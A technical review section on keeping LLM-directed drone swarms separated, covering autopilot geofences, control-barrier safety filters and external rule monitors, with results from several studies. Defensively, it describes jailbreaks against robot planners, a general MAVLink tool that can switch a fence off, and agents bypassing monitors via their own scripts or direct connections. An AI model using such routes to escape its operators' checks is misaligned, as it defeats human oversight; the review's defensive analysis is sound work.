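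A model can also contribute during the flight if a late answer does no harm. In *UAV-Flow++* (2026), a ground station predicts short series of movements, and the drone's software skips ahead to the waypoints that still make sense after the delay. In *VLM-MPPI* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a planner generates six routes around the obstacles, such as keeping left or flying high, and a hosted model picks the one that best fits the user's instruction, based on where the drone should be when the answer arrives. Until then, the drone keeps to the last behaviour the model chose, while the planner updates the route 20 times a second.

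## How do hard-coded controllers and safety filters enforce separation?

A drone can safely wait for a slow model only if faster code is already keeping it out of danger. The autopilot includes some of that code, but its limits mostly concern fixed boundaries and crewed aircraft, so a swarm needs more code to keep its own drones apart.

### Limits built into autopilots

An autopilot enforces a geofence by comparing its own position with the boundary. ArduPilot's *GeoFencing* describes cylinders around the launch point, polygons and circles that a vehicle must stay inside or outside, and altitude limits. PX4's *Geofence* describes similar shapes, which apply in every flight mode. The fence works the same way whether a model or a human pilot sends the drone toward the boundary.

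The operator chooses what happens when the vehicle breaches a fence. PX4 and ArduPilot can both respond with only a report or a warning, although PX4 more commonly sends the vehicle back to a safe location. ArduPilot's *Inclusion and Exclusion Fences* describes its fences as an attempt to stop the vehicle, usually by starting an action such as a return to launch. ArduPilot also accepts a MAVLink command that switches the fence off, so a designer who gives the model a general tool for sending MAVLink messages also gives it a way to remove the limit.

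Some geofences act before a vehicle reaches the boundary. Balachandran, Narkawicz and colleagues, at NASA and the National Institute of Aerospace, developed one that restricts the vehicle's velocity to prevent a breach, accounting for its dynamics and sensor errors. They proved several of their formulas with proof-checking software.

Geofences could keep the drones in a swarm apart if each drone had its own fenced area, with a gap of at least $d_{\min}$ between areas. This would suit drones that hover over separate parts of a field, but it would not work for a formation change in which their paths have to cross.

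For moving traffic, PX4's *Detect and Avoid* compares the drone's position with the positions other aircraft broadcast. One version has four levels of conflict. The most severe level applies when another aircraft is within about 153 m horizontally and 30 m vertically, and the next applies within 610 m horizontally and 76 m vertically. For each level, the operator chooses whether PX4 should warn, hold position, return, land or terminate the flight.

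These distances suit an encounter with a crewed aircraft. Ten drones parked 5 m apart and broadcasting their positions would all be at the most severe conflict level before take-off. PX4 will not arm a drone while its most urgent conflict would trigger an automatic action, so the swarm could not take off unless the operator changed the settings.

The flight mode matters even more, because PX4 makes no automatic avoidance manoeuvre in Offboard mode, the mode for commands from an outside computer. A drone that an LLM agent flies this way gets only the warnings and the check before take-off. In other modes, PX4 acts only when the overall conflict level rises, so it does not send another command if a second aircraft becomes the most urgent threat at the same level.

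ArduPilot's *ADS-B* describes a similar feature for avoiding crewed aircraft, named after the system aircraft use to broadcast their positions. When ArduPilot predicts a near miss, it can make the drone climb or descend, move sideways, hover or return. It checks for conflicts once a second, which is too slow for drones a few metres apart. The documentation also warns that the avoidance features are still under development.

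ArduPilot can also avoid objects detected by the drone's own distance sensors. According to ArduPilot's *Simple Object Avoidance*, a copter in Loiter mode stops when it approaches an object head-on, even if the pilot keeps pushing it forward. If it approaches a fence at an angle, it can slide along it. In some other modes, a determined pilot can still fly into the object. ArduPilot's *Copter Object Avoidance* lists automatic missions among the modes that still need this protection. A designer therefore has to check which protections work in the mode that the model's commands use.

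### A speed limit that tightens with distance

A control barrier function turns a limit on distance into a limit on velocity. As before, let $r$ be the position of drone 2 relative to drone 1 and $v$ its relative velocity. Define

$$h = \lVert r \rVert^2 - d_{\min}^2.$$

This number is positive while the drones are farther apart than the minimum separation, zero at the limit and negative after a breach. Its rate of change is

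$$\frac{dh}{dt} = 2\, r \cdot v,$$

which is negative when the drones are getting closer. The rule is to allow only commands for which

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer chooses, measured per second. The margin $h$ may shrink, but the less of it remains, the more slowly it may do so. If the rule holds at every moment, then

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\, e^{-\alpha t}.$$

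The right-hand side gets smaller and smaller but never reaches zero, so two drones that start outside the minimum separation stay outside it.

Suppose the drones fly straight at each other across a gap $g$, with closing speed $c$. Then $r \cdot v = -gc$, and the rule becomes

$$c \le \frac{\alpha\,(g^2 - d_{\min}^2)}{2g}.$$

With a gap of 8 m, $d_{\min} = 5$ m and $\alpha = 1$, the highest allowed closing speed is $(64 - 25)/16 \approx 2.4$ m/s.

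| Gap | Highest closing speed ($d_{\min} = 5$ m, $\alpha = 1$) |
|---|---|
| 20 m | 9.4 m/s |
| 12 m | 5.0 m/s |
| 8 m | 2.4 m/s |
| 6 m | 0.9 m/s |
| 5 m | 0 m/s |

The drones slow down gradually, so the designer doesn't have to pick a single distance at which an alarm goes off. Doubling $\alpha$ doubles every speed in the table, which lets the drones approach faster but makes them brake later and harder. Movement at right angles to the line between the drones doesn't count toward the limit, so two drones can fly side by side at any speed.

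### Choosing the nearest allowed command

A safety filter checks the velocities that the model or planner requests against this rule. If they satisfy it, the filter passes them on unchanged. Otherwise, it replaces them with the closest allowed velocities.

For two drones, the answer is a short formula. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the requested velocities, $n$ the unit vector pointing from drone 1 to drone 2, and $c_{\max}$ the highest allowed closing speed. The excess closing speed is

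$$e = n \cdot (w_1 - w_2) - c_{\max}.$$

If $e$ is positive, the filter sends

$$u_1 = w_1 - \tfrac{e}{2}\,n, \qquad u_2 = w_2 + \tfrac{e}{2}\,n.$$

Suppose the model tells both drones to fly at each other at 3 m/s when they are 8 m apart. They would close at 6 m/s, but the filter allows only 2.4 m/s, so it slows each drone by 1.8 m/s, to 1.2 m/s. If drone 1 were also moving sideways at 2 m/s, it would keep that sideways speed. If drone 2 were supposed to hover while drone 1 approached too fast, the filter would slow drone 1 and make drone 2 back away.

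Ten drones have 45 of these inequalities. A solver looks for the set of velocities that satisfies all of them and is closest to the request. If no pair has already broken the limit, a solution always exists in this simple model, because stopping every drone satisfies every inequality. Unlike a monitor that can only refuse commands, the filter also slows drones that are already converging.

The model's output enters the calculation only as $w_1$ and $w_2$. However confused the model is, it can't change the inequality.

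### Limited thrust, wrong positions and deadlock

The guarantee is a statement about a mathematical model of the drones, and it can fail when the real drones behave differently.

The simple version of the filter assumes that a drone reaches its commanded velocity instantly. With $\alpha = 4$, it would allow a closing speed of 9.75 m/s across the 8 m gap. Two drones that each brake at 2.5 m/s² need 9.5 m to stop from that speed, but they have only 3 m before they break the 5 m limit. The solver would find an allowed command at every step until the motors could no longer carry it out.

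A filter can avoid this by taking the drones' braking into account. With no delay, the trigger-distance formula from the previous section can be rearranged to

$$c \le \sqrt{4a\,(g - d_{\min})},$$

which is 5.5 m/s in this example. The rule with $\alpha = 1$ stays well below that speed at 8 m. At gaps much above 20 m, however, even that rule can call for harder braking than 2.5 m/s², so a real system also needs a cap on speed.

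The filter also depends on accurate drone positions. If each position can be wrong by up to 2 m, the true gap can be 4 m smaller than the measured one. To be sure of a 5 m gap, the designer therefore has to enforce a measured gap of 9 m. Large errors may also trigger a failsafe. According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, a preset action takes over when the autopilot's position estimate becomes unreliable in a mode that needs satellite positioning. The filter may then be unable to steer that drone and has to keep the others away from it.

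Splitting the correction equally between two drones works only if both follow the filter. An outside aircraft won't make its half, so the filtered drone must make the whole correction, which may be impossible if the other aircraft is faster.

Even a filter that works perfectly can leave drones stuck. Suppose two drones have to swap places and fly toward each other exactly head-on. The filter slows them as the gap shrinks toward 5 m. It changes their velocities only along the line between them, so neither drone moves sideways. They stay at least 5 m apart but never reach their destinations.

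A guardrail prompt could help here. The drones are barely moving, so the model has time to read "Drones 4 and 7 are blocking each other, send drone 7 around" and work out a detour. If its answer is wrong, the filter still keeps the drones apart.

### Flight tests on an F-16

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter of this kind on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 fighter jet modified for testing flight software. Their "Guardrails" are control code, not prompts. A human pilot tried to break the limits during flights at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024.

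The filter deals with limited control authority by using a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft started that turn now. If the predicted path would stay within the limits, the current state is safe. Let $m$ be the smallest margin along that path. The filter then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,m)}.$$

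$\lambda$ is close to zero far from a limit, so the pilot flies normally. It rises to one at the edge of the safe region, where the backup manoeuvre takes over completely. The constant $\beta$ sets how early the change begins. This method needs no solver, but its output isn't necessarily the allowed command closest to the pilot's command.

The team completed all 14 planned test points over five flights. In the altitude test, the pilot tried to push through a ceiling of 22,700 feet (6,900 m) and then a floor of 18,700 feet (5,700 m), and the aircraft stayed between them. In the geofence test, the filter banked the aircraft until it flew parallel to the boundary. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll toward the forbidden side, but the aircraft did not cross the boundary. The last test ran for ten minutes and combined a geofence, an altitude floor and limits on g-force. The pilot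 tried to break the limits several times, and the aircraft never crossed the geofence or the floor.

The filter kept the commanded g-force between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured force went past those limits by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues had assumed that the aircraft's response to such commands was simpler than it really was. They write that a small extra margin or a better model would remove the overshoot. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup manoeuvre. Stronger intervention would have reduced this, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control.

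These are strong results for code that must enforce a limit despite bad commands, since a pilot who keeps trying to cross a boundary is a harsher test than an operator who makes occasional mistakes. But the boundaries were fixed and there was no other aircraft to avoid. Singletary and colleagues list collision avoidance as future work, which would require an evasive backup manoeuvre and knowing the distance to the other aircraft. Singletary also runs a company that sells this kind of technology, so independent tests would be valuable.

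### Language models above a filter

*SwarmGPT* divides the work between a language model and a filter. GPT-4 designs a drone show from a song's beats, loudness and chords. It can write coordinates for each drone or combine 12 ready-made movements, such as a spiral or a wave. The filter then searches for a smooth path for each drone that reaches the required positions on the beat, stays within speed and thrust limits, and keeps out of an ellipsoid around each neighbour's predicted position.

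This filter looks several steps ahead, so it can plan a detour early instead of only slowing the drones down. In simulation, GPT-4's unfiltered designs brought drones closer together than the minimum distance, and the filter prevented this with little change to the shows. With 20 drones, the filtered paths differed from the planned ones by an average of 8 cm for the ready-made movements and 23 cm for written coordinates.

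The filter can't fix every plan. If GPT-4 sends two drones to the same point on the same beat, no path can satisfy both the timing and the separation. When GPT-4 wrote coordinates, about half of its plans for ten drones were usable, and none were for the largest swarms. When it used ready-made movements, the share of usable plans fell from about 85% for small swarms to 65% for 200 drones. Sending GPT-4 a report of what had gone wrong, at most twice per show, raised that share to between 85% and 100%.

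Text is therefore useful in *SwarmGPT* before take-off, when re-prompting fixes plans that the filter can't use, but the filter handles separation. The team flew up to 20 real drones indoors, with cameras tracking their positions, but computed the paths in advance to avoid delays and make sure that the filter found a solution. That makes the real flights better evidence for checking a plan before take-off than for filtering commands in the air.

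In *SkySim*, the filter runs during the flight, but only in simulation. Gemini 3.5 Pro turns a request such as "form a circle" into one target point per drone, which took about 50 seconds for 30 drones. Meanwhile, a controller updates the drones' velocities 20 times a second, moving each drone toward its target and away from any neighbour closer than 0.8 m.

The drones did not collide in any test, including one that sent all ten to the same point. But they did come within 0.8 m of each other, both in that test and in dense formations. This is expected, because the repulsion in *SkySim* starts at 0.8 m. To keep the drones at least 0.8 m apart, the repulsion would have to start at a greater distance.

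An earlier start would still not guarantee separation. The attraction is 1 m/s for every metre between a drone and its target. The repulsion from one neighbour is 2 m/s for every metre the gap is below 0.8 m, so it can't exceed 1.6 m/s. The program adds the two and then caps the total at 0.5 m/s. If two drones meet exactly head-on, each with 3 m still to fly, the attraction of 3 m/s outweighs the repulsion, and these formulas would drive the drones into each other. The ten drones that swapped places in *SkySim* may have avoided this because the repulsion from several neighbours adds up.

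In cluttered spaces, the attraction and repulsion can cancel out and leave a drone stuck short of its target. *SkySim* lists this as a weakness and proposes a controller that plans ahead. It also notes that the simulation used error-free positions, whereas real sensors would introduce errors.

### Removing the filter

*SAGE-LLM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a system with and without its filter, using a simulated drone that chases another drone among obstacles. A language model picks a general direction of movement. The filter, which is code based on a control barrier function, then checks a cone of directions around that choice, since the drone may not follow the chosen direction exactly. A separate retrieval component looks up relevant tactics in a knowledge base and adds them to the model's context.

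| Barrier check | Retrieval | Target caught | Episodes without danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 80% | 85% |
| On | Off | 55% | 90% |
| Off | On | 70% | 45% |
| Off | Off | 50% | 60% |

The drone's safety came mostly from the coded barrier check. With retrieval on, removing the check reduced the share of episodes without danger from 85% to 45%. The retrieved text helped the drone catch its target, but without the barrier check it seems to have made the drone less safe. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the retrieved tactics encouraged aggressive manoeuvres.

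The number of episodes isn't stated. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 5%, which would fit 20 episodes per row. If so, 85% and 90% differ by one episode, while 85% and 45% differ by eight.

Even with both components on, 15% of episodes contained a violation, so the system did not enforce a hard limit. Across the language models tested, 65% to 85% of episodes were free of danger with the barrier check on. If the check had fully enforced the limit, the choice of model would have affected how often the drone caught its target but not how often it broke the limit.

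One likely reason is that the check examines the model's general plan before other components turn it into movements. When the check finds a plan dangerous, a second language-model controller carries out the avoidance manoeuvre. A filter like the one in the two-drone example would come last and examine the velocity that the drone actually receives.

The full system was safe in 99.68% of time steps but only 85% of episodes, so it looks much safer when results are reported by time step. The test involved obstacles rather than other drones in a swarm, so it doesn't give a rate for lost separation between drones.

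### When the positions are wrong

The strongest evidence against filtering commands comes from a July 2026 study of small delivery drones with poor satellite positioning. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) simulated about 65 drones per episode on routes that cross and merge. A learned policy decided once a second whether each drone should slow down, hold its speed or speed up. The policy was a reinforcement-learning controller, not an LLM, and had learned from rewards and penalties over millions of simulated interactions.

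The policy had trained with accurate positions. In the test, Zongo and Wei added errors of up to 60 m in each horizontal coordinate and 2 m/s in speed that made dangerous encounters look safe. They compared two remedies, both of which start by calculating the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the faulty readings. One filters the policy's actions with a control barrier function applied to that worst case. The other gives the worst-case positions and speeds to the policy and uses its decision unchanged.

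Filtering the actions brought no measurable improvement. Correcting the observations reduced near mid-air collisions (defined here as passes closer than 100 m) from an average of 0.24 per episode to 0.02. The table compares the policy with and without corrected observations.

| Size of the errors, as a share of the maximum | Near collisions per episode, uncorrected | Near collisions per episode, corrected |
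|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to the time span each method covers. The barrier function checks the distance and closing speed one second from now. The policy had learned sequences of speed changes that resolve an encounter over many seconds. For example, a drone might speed up to pass ahead of another at a merge, which briefly brings the two closer. A filter that interrupts this maneuver halfway could leave the drone in the other's path. Corrected observations let the policy detect the danger and use everything it has learned.

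The details support this explanation. The filter almost always had an allowed action, so a lack of options was not the problem. When Zongo and Wei assumed the largest possible errors, the filter overrode nearly every decision at low error levels, but safety didn't improve. When they made the barrier function very sensitive to closing speed, the filtered policy did worse than the policy alone.

This was also a difficult setting for an action filter. The filter could change a drone's speed only in steps of about 2.6 m/s and could not make the drone turn, climb or stop. Zongo and Wei designed the barrier function by hand and added it after training. Each check predicted the effect of one drone's speed change while assuming that the other drone kept its speed. Zongo and Wei write that their results don't show that such filters are ineffective in general, and they cite studies in which a policy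 and barrier function trained together worked well.

When the positions were already accurate, correcting the observations raised near collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode, because the policy reacted to dangers that weren't there. The size of the correction has to match the real errors, which nobody knows exactly during a flight.

The result gives some support to the idea behind guardrail prompts, since informing a decision-maker worked better here than overriding it. But the policy already knew how to keep drones apart when it had good information, and it received corrected positions every second. An LLM given the text "assume drone 7 is 40 m closer than it appears" may not respond nearly as well. Near collisions also still happened after the correction. According to Zongo and Wei, only action filtering offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the policy, which could matter to a regulator.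 A designer could also correct the policy's observations and then filter its actions, but the study did not test this combination.

### A model that sets the clearances

In the October 2026 study by Cai and colleagues, the small onboard model sets clearances and a planner enforces them. For each kind of object, the model determines whether it can move and how large a box the drone should avoid around it. The planner rejects any route that enters a box and calculates the flight path outside it. If a person disappears behind a car, the planner keeps the person's box in place for three seconds.

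The model never sends a movement command. If its answer doesn't fit the required format, the program uses a cautious default box. The landing results given earlier came from an open field. The table adds results for an urban area and a forest, and each figure is based on 50 simulated trials. A landing counted as a success if the drone came down within 0.5 m of its target without entering the 1 m buffer around a person.

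| System | Open field | Urban | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 34% | 28% | 32% |
| Planner and model without safety notes | 6% | 12% | 6% |
| Planner and model with safety notes and a fixed reply format | 96% | 74% | 80% |

All three rows use the same planner, so the large differences come from the constraints it received. A planner enforces whatever clearance it is given, even a bad one.

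The extra clearance also makes flights longer and less smooth. In the urban tests where collisions fell by two-thirds, the average path grew from 54.5 to 68.7 m, and the sharpest changes in acceleration became 2.6 times as large. The drone crashed in one of 20 flights, compared with three of 20 for the planner alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Cai and colleagues have not yet compared their model with a fixed, hand-written list of clearances. Such a list might work just as well for people, cars and trucks, and the model would be more useful for objects nobody thought to list. A designer can limit the damage from a bad answer by letting the model increase a clearance but never reduce it below a minimum set in code.

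## What does an external monitor add to a prompt?

A safety filter suits limits that can be written as inequalities about positions and speeds. Other flight rules concern the order of events, such as a rule that drone 7 must not enter a crossing until drone 4 has left it. An external monitor can check these rules before each action. It blocks any action that would break one and can send the reason to the model.

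### From a rule to a blocked action

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built a monitor for robots that carry out household tasks. One of their rules is "don't go to bedside table before going to bookshelf". A language model translates the sentence into linear temporal logic, a notation for what must be true always, eventually, or until something else happens. The result is

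$$\neg\,\text{at table}\;\; \mathsf{W}\;\; \text{at bookshelf}.$$

The sign $\neg$ means "not". $\mathsf{W}$, or "weak until", means that the left side must stay true until the right side becomes true, or forever if it never does.

An expert then checks the formula, because a small difference can change the rule. For example, the ordinary "until" operator, $\mathsf{U}$, also requires the condition on its right to become true eventually, so a robot would break the rule if it finished a task without going to the bookshelf.

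Software turns the formula into an automaton, which is a short list of states and the events that lead from one to another.

| Current state | Robot reaches the bookshelf | Robot reaches the bedside table | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Satisfied | Broken | Waiting |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

Suppose the task is to fetch a book from the bedside table and put it on the bookshelf. The agent proposes walking to the table. Before the robot moves, the monitor works out what would be true afterwards. The move would put the automaton in "Broken", so the monitor blocks it and the automaton stays in "Waiting". A separate call to a language model explains the violation, and the program adds the explanation to the agent's context. The agent then proposes going to the bookshelf first. Once the robot has been there, the monitor lets it go to the table.

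In the run that Yang and colleagues print for this ten-rule task, the monitor blocked the agent four times, twice when it tried to stop. One rule required the robot to visit the television at some point after shelving the book. The monitor enforces such an "eventually" rule by refusing to end the run until the robot has done so. The Web-of-Drones program injects its landing guardrail at the same point, when the agent tries to end the run.

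Code can do the check itself without a language model, and does it better. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) had models read logs of an agent's actions and look for broken rules. The models' temporal reasoning got worse with more rules and with greater distance between related events. A small model that only labelled the events, combined with code that applied the temporal logic, matched or beat frontier models that judged the whole log.

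For the crossing, the rule would be "drone 7 does not enter" $\mathsf{W}$ "drone 4 has left". The monitor receives only a true or false value for each statement, so other code has to calculate those values from the drones' positions.

### The Safety Chip experiment

In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested their monitor, the Safety Chip, with GPT-4 on 20 tasks in a household simulator. Each task had one to five rules. In one set of tests, the rules covered only the order in which the robot could enter four rooms, while the other set added rules about objects, such as closing the fridge after opening it. The prompt included an example with the exact steps needed for the task, so most of the difficulty came from the rules.

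| Agent | Rooms: task completed | Rooms: no rule broken | Objects: task completed | Objects: no rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Rules in the prompt, reworded by experts | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Monitor, unverified formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Monitor, expert-verified formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

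Between 54% and 62% of runs were safe when the rules were only in the prompt, compared with 100% when the monitor used verified formulas. The design nearly guaranteed that 100%, because the simulator supplied the true state of every object and the formulas were correct. The completion rate is more informative, since the agent still finished 98% of its tasks, which means the blocks rarely left it stuck.

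Unverified translations made the monitor less safe and less useful, because a wrong formula can allow a dangerous action or block a harmless one.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of blocking an action from the effect of explaining the violation. The prompt-only agent received its rules once and got no message when it broke one, while the monitored agent got an explanation each time. Yang and colleagues did not include a third agent that received the same explanation but could still carry out the action, which would have tested a guardrail prompt directly.

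They also ran the system on Spot, a four-legged robot, with up to ten rules per task. The agent with rules in its prompt completed 98% of its runs but was safe in only 34%. The monitored agent also completed 98% and was safe in all of them. The prompt-only agent was safe in 75% of runs with fewer than five rules and in none with more than five.

These averages come from only two tasks, each run twice. If the team did this for every number of rules from one to ten, each agent had 40 runs. The temperature was zero, so the second run of each task probably added little information. The drop to 0% is still large, and it fits the later studies in which models followed fewer of their instructions as the number of instructions grew.

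In three further tests, the rules made the task impossible. The monitored agent gave up without breaking any rules, while the other agents attempted the task and broke some.

### Newer models and the same question

Nobody seems to have directly repeated the Safety Chip experiment with newer models. The closest test uses customer-service tasks instead of robots. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave agents a written policy for a shop or an airline, with rules such as confirming a customer's identity before looking up an order. Their system, Agent-C, checks each tool call against a formal version of the policy before the call runs. It rejects any call that would break the policy and prompts the model for another.

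| Tasks | Model | Policy kept, prompt only | Task completed within policy, prompt only | Task completed within policy, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 77% | 80% |
| Shop | GPT-5 | 92% | 71% | 74% |
| Airline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 42% | 44% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 71% | 38% | 43% |

With Agent-C, both models followed the policy in every run. Prompt-only compliance, at least for the shop, was much higher than GPT-4's in the household tests, but the tasks are too different to show how much models have improved. Compliance fell when the simulated customer tried to get the agent to break the policy, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed it in only 24% of those shop conversations.

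Completion rates rose slightly in all four rows, so enforcement didn't reduce the useful work these agents completed. If the model can't produce an acceptable call after several attempts, Agent-C makes a harmless call that only reports an error. This fallback is reasonable for a shop's database, which doesn't change while the agent waits, but less so for a drone, which keeps moving.

### Rules written for the situation

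Experts can verify ten formulas for one building, but they can't do this for every place a robot might go. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system in which a second language model writes the formulas during the run. This model reads general rules, such as "do not physically harm anyone", and a map of the robot's surroundings, then reasons about how each rule applies. For a map with a person on it, the model might write "never go to person 1", and for one with a doorway, "after going to the doorway, leave it again".

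An automaton then checks the robot's plan against these formulas. The model that writes them doesn't receive the user's request, so a manipulative request can't directly influence the formulas.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard mainly against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. In simulation, the strongest jailbreak made the unprotected GPT-4o planner produce harmful plans 92% of the time. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3% and didn't block any of the safe tasks. When the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal workings, 5.2% of attacks succeeded. Across 35 harmful requests on a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard reduced the jailbreaks' success rate from 100% to 0%.

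The remaining failures come from the formulas, because the automaton applies them exactly. When the team removed the second model's reasoning step, the model left out some rules and got others wrong, and the share of successful attacks in the simulated office building rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. So RoboGuard still relies on the second model to write correct formulas, even though it stays safe when the planning model ignores its instructions.

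The formulas also restrict destinations rather than routes, so "Never go to person 1" would allow a route to a chair that passes 10 cm from that person. Ravichandran and colleagues write that temporal logic may be the wrong language where continuous motion is critical to safety, although a designer could put a different kind of check at the same point in the system.

### AgentSpec and its driving tests

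*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a language for writing monitor rules by hand. Each rule has an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user, run a fixed action, or tell the model which rule it would break and let it choose again. That last response is much like a guardrail prompt, so a designer can decide rule by rule whether to rely on text or code.

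When the vehicle ahead is closer than 10 m, one driving rule sets the distances the driving software must keep, such as 10 m when following and 20 m when overtaking. The rule doesn't block any action, and the software's own planner works out how to keep those distances.

With hand-written rules, the simulated car obeyed the law in every run across eight scenarios, including two that had previously ended in collisions. The driver was Apollo, a conventional self-driving system, so the result is evidence about the rules but not about controlling a language model. Eight scenarios is also a very small sample.

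The team then had OpenAI's o1 write the rules, and these worked in five of the eight scenarios. Its rules for traffic lights were wrong, and its speed limit for fog and rain covered only the fast lane. Its collision rule made the car stop suddenly when an obstacle was within 5 m. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² can stop in 5 m only if it is travelling at less than

$$\sqrt{2 \times 8 \times 5} \approx 8.9 \text{ m/s},$$

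or about 32 km/h. The rule passed its tests, but it would fail at ordinary city speeds.

AgentSpec took one to three milliseconds to check a condition in its developers' tests with coding agents and household robots. For the household robots, it prevented every hazardous task in ten categories, while the share of safe tasks completed fell only from 59% to 54%.

When Kamath and colleagues wrote the policies for their shop and airline tests as AgentSpec rules, an agent running Qwen3-32B followed them 84% and 79% of the time. They attribute the violations partly to AgentSpec's language, which can't express conditions about the state of the tools, such as who owns an order. AgentSpec therefore can't enforce rules that depend on those conditions.

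### Recovery instead of refusal

Blocking an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. Each turn, a language model reads a description of the obstacles and chooses left, right or straight on. The car can't stop, so refusing the model's choice doesn't prevent a crash.

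Their guardrail, ReGuard, estimates whether the car can still avoid every future collision. Let $\ell(s_t)$ be the distance from the car to the nearest obstacle or road edge at time $t$, negative after a collision. The value of the current state is

$$V = \max_{\text{steering}}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; \ell(s_t),$$

the smallest distance that will occur if the car steers as well as possible from now on. If $V$ is negative, no sequence of steering commands can prevent a collision. ReGuard accepts the model's choice if it estimates that the car can still stay safe afterwards, and otherwise steers the car itself.

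ReGuard is a small language model that learned these estimates from simulated driving. When it steered all the time, the car reached its goal in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning succeeded in 40%. A version of the guardrail that received the car's true position instead of a text description succeeded in 85%.

Pandya and colleagues also tried a monitor that simply stopped the run when it detected danger. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended before the crash. Adding a recovery policy hardly helped, because this monitor checked only whether the next action would cause a collision. It often intervened too late to steer away.

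In the test most relevant to guardrail prompts, ReGuard gave advice instead of steering. It received the correct action from the version with the true position and had to persuade a simulated driver, itself a language model, to take it. With an ordinary driver, 85% of runs succeeded, about the same as when the version with the true position steered directly. Success fell to 53% when the driver was told to follow only advice it found urgent.

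Even at its best, ReGuard doesn't enforce a hard limit, because its estimates can be wrong. Other learned guardrails have the same weakness. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents one for software agents that predicts where a series of actions is heading. Each check takes only 25 milliseconds, but the guardrail's safety rate in a live test was 73%.

### Checking predicted drone paths

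*A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, July 2026) describes a safety model that applies the idea of a monitor to separation. The model treats every command as a request that the drone may refuse. The requests come from a person's speech, gestures or button presses, but the same check would work for an LLM agent's tool calls.

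The software first turns a request such as "go left" into a small movement, at most 1 m sideways or 0.5 m up or down. It then predicts the path $\pi_{\text{self}}$ and compares it with the predicted path $\pi_d$ of every nearby drone $d$. The drone may move only if

$$\text{Sep3D}(\pi_{\text{self}}, \pi_d) \ge S_{\min} \quad \text{for every } d,$$

where Sep3D is the smallest distance between the two paths and $S_{\min}$ is the minimum separation. The software also checks the terrain, the drone's speed and the age of its data about other drones. If that data is too old, it blocks the movement.

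When a path fails the distance check, the software shortens it step by step until it passes. It rejects the request only if no length is safe. In the 20 m square from the star-formation discussion, two drones' diagonal paths cross at right angles in the middle. That example illustrates how this shortening could work for a longer flight.

Suppose drone 1 is already flying and $S_{\min}$ is 5 m. The crossing point is 14.1 m along drone 2's path, so the software can approve the first 9.1 m. Drone 2 stops there, and drone 1 passes exactly 5 m in front of it. Drone 2 can then request the rest of its flight. In practice, the designer would add a margin for errors in position and braking.

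A second check runs during the movement. If it finds or predicts a violation, the drone stops and hovers. This covers changes that the first check couldn't predict, such as another drone leaving its planned path. But hovering is safe only if no other drone is about to fly through that spot, and the other drones' plans may depend on this one continuing to move.

Evidence on what an external monitor adds is thin so far. Nelson and colleagues tested a prototype with a simple simulated drone, which stopped or shortened its movements when obstacles appeared. The prototype relied on a separate system to keep drones apart by reserving airspace for each one. The simulation left out wind, GPS drift and communication delays, and they didn't report how often drones came too close.

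### How a monitor can fail

A monitor fails if its rules are wrong, as with the Safety Chip's unverified formulas and o1's traffic-light rules, or if its information about the world is wrong. Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor never reports a violation or a success incorrectly, but the proof assumes that every event is labeled correctly. If a position error causes "drone 4 has left the crossing" to be labeled true too early, the monitor will apply the rule correctly and still let drone 7 fly into drone 4.

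Some actions may never reach the monitor. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) compared the records of several controls for software agents with activity observed at the operating-system level. Each control checked only the actions that passed through the point where it was installed. Even when a control checked every tool call, the agent could write files or open network connections unchecked by other routes. Toyoda and colleagues add that a control can check an action and still make the wrong decision.

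A monitor on a drone's "go to" tool wouldn't check commands that the agent sends by running its own scripts and connecting to the autopilot directly. Such a script might keep sending commands after the tool call that started it has ended. The simplest remedy is to let only the monitor's program use the radio link.

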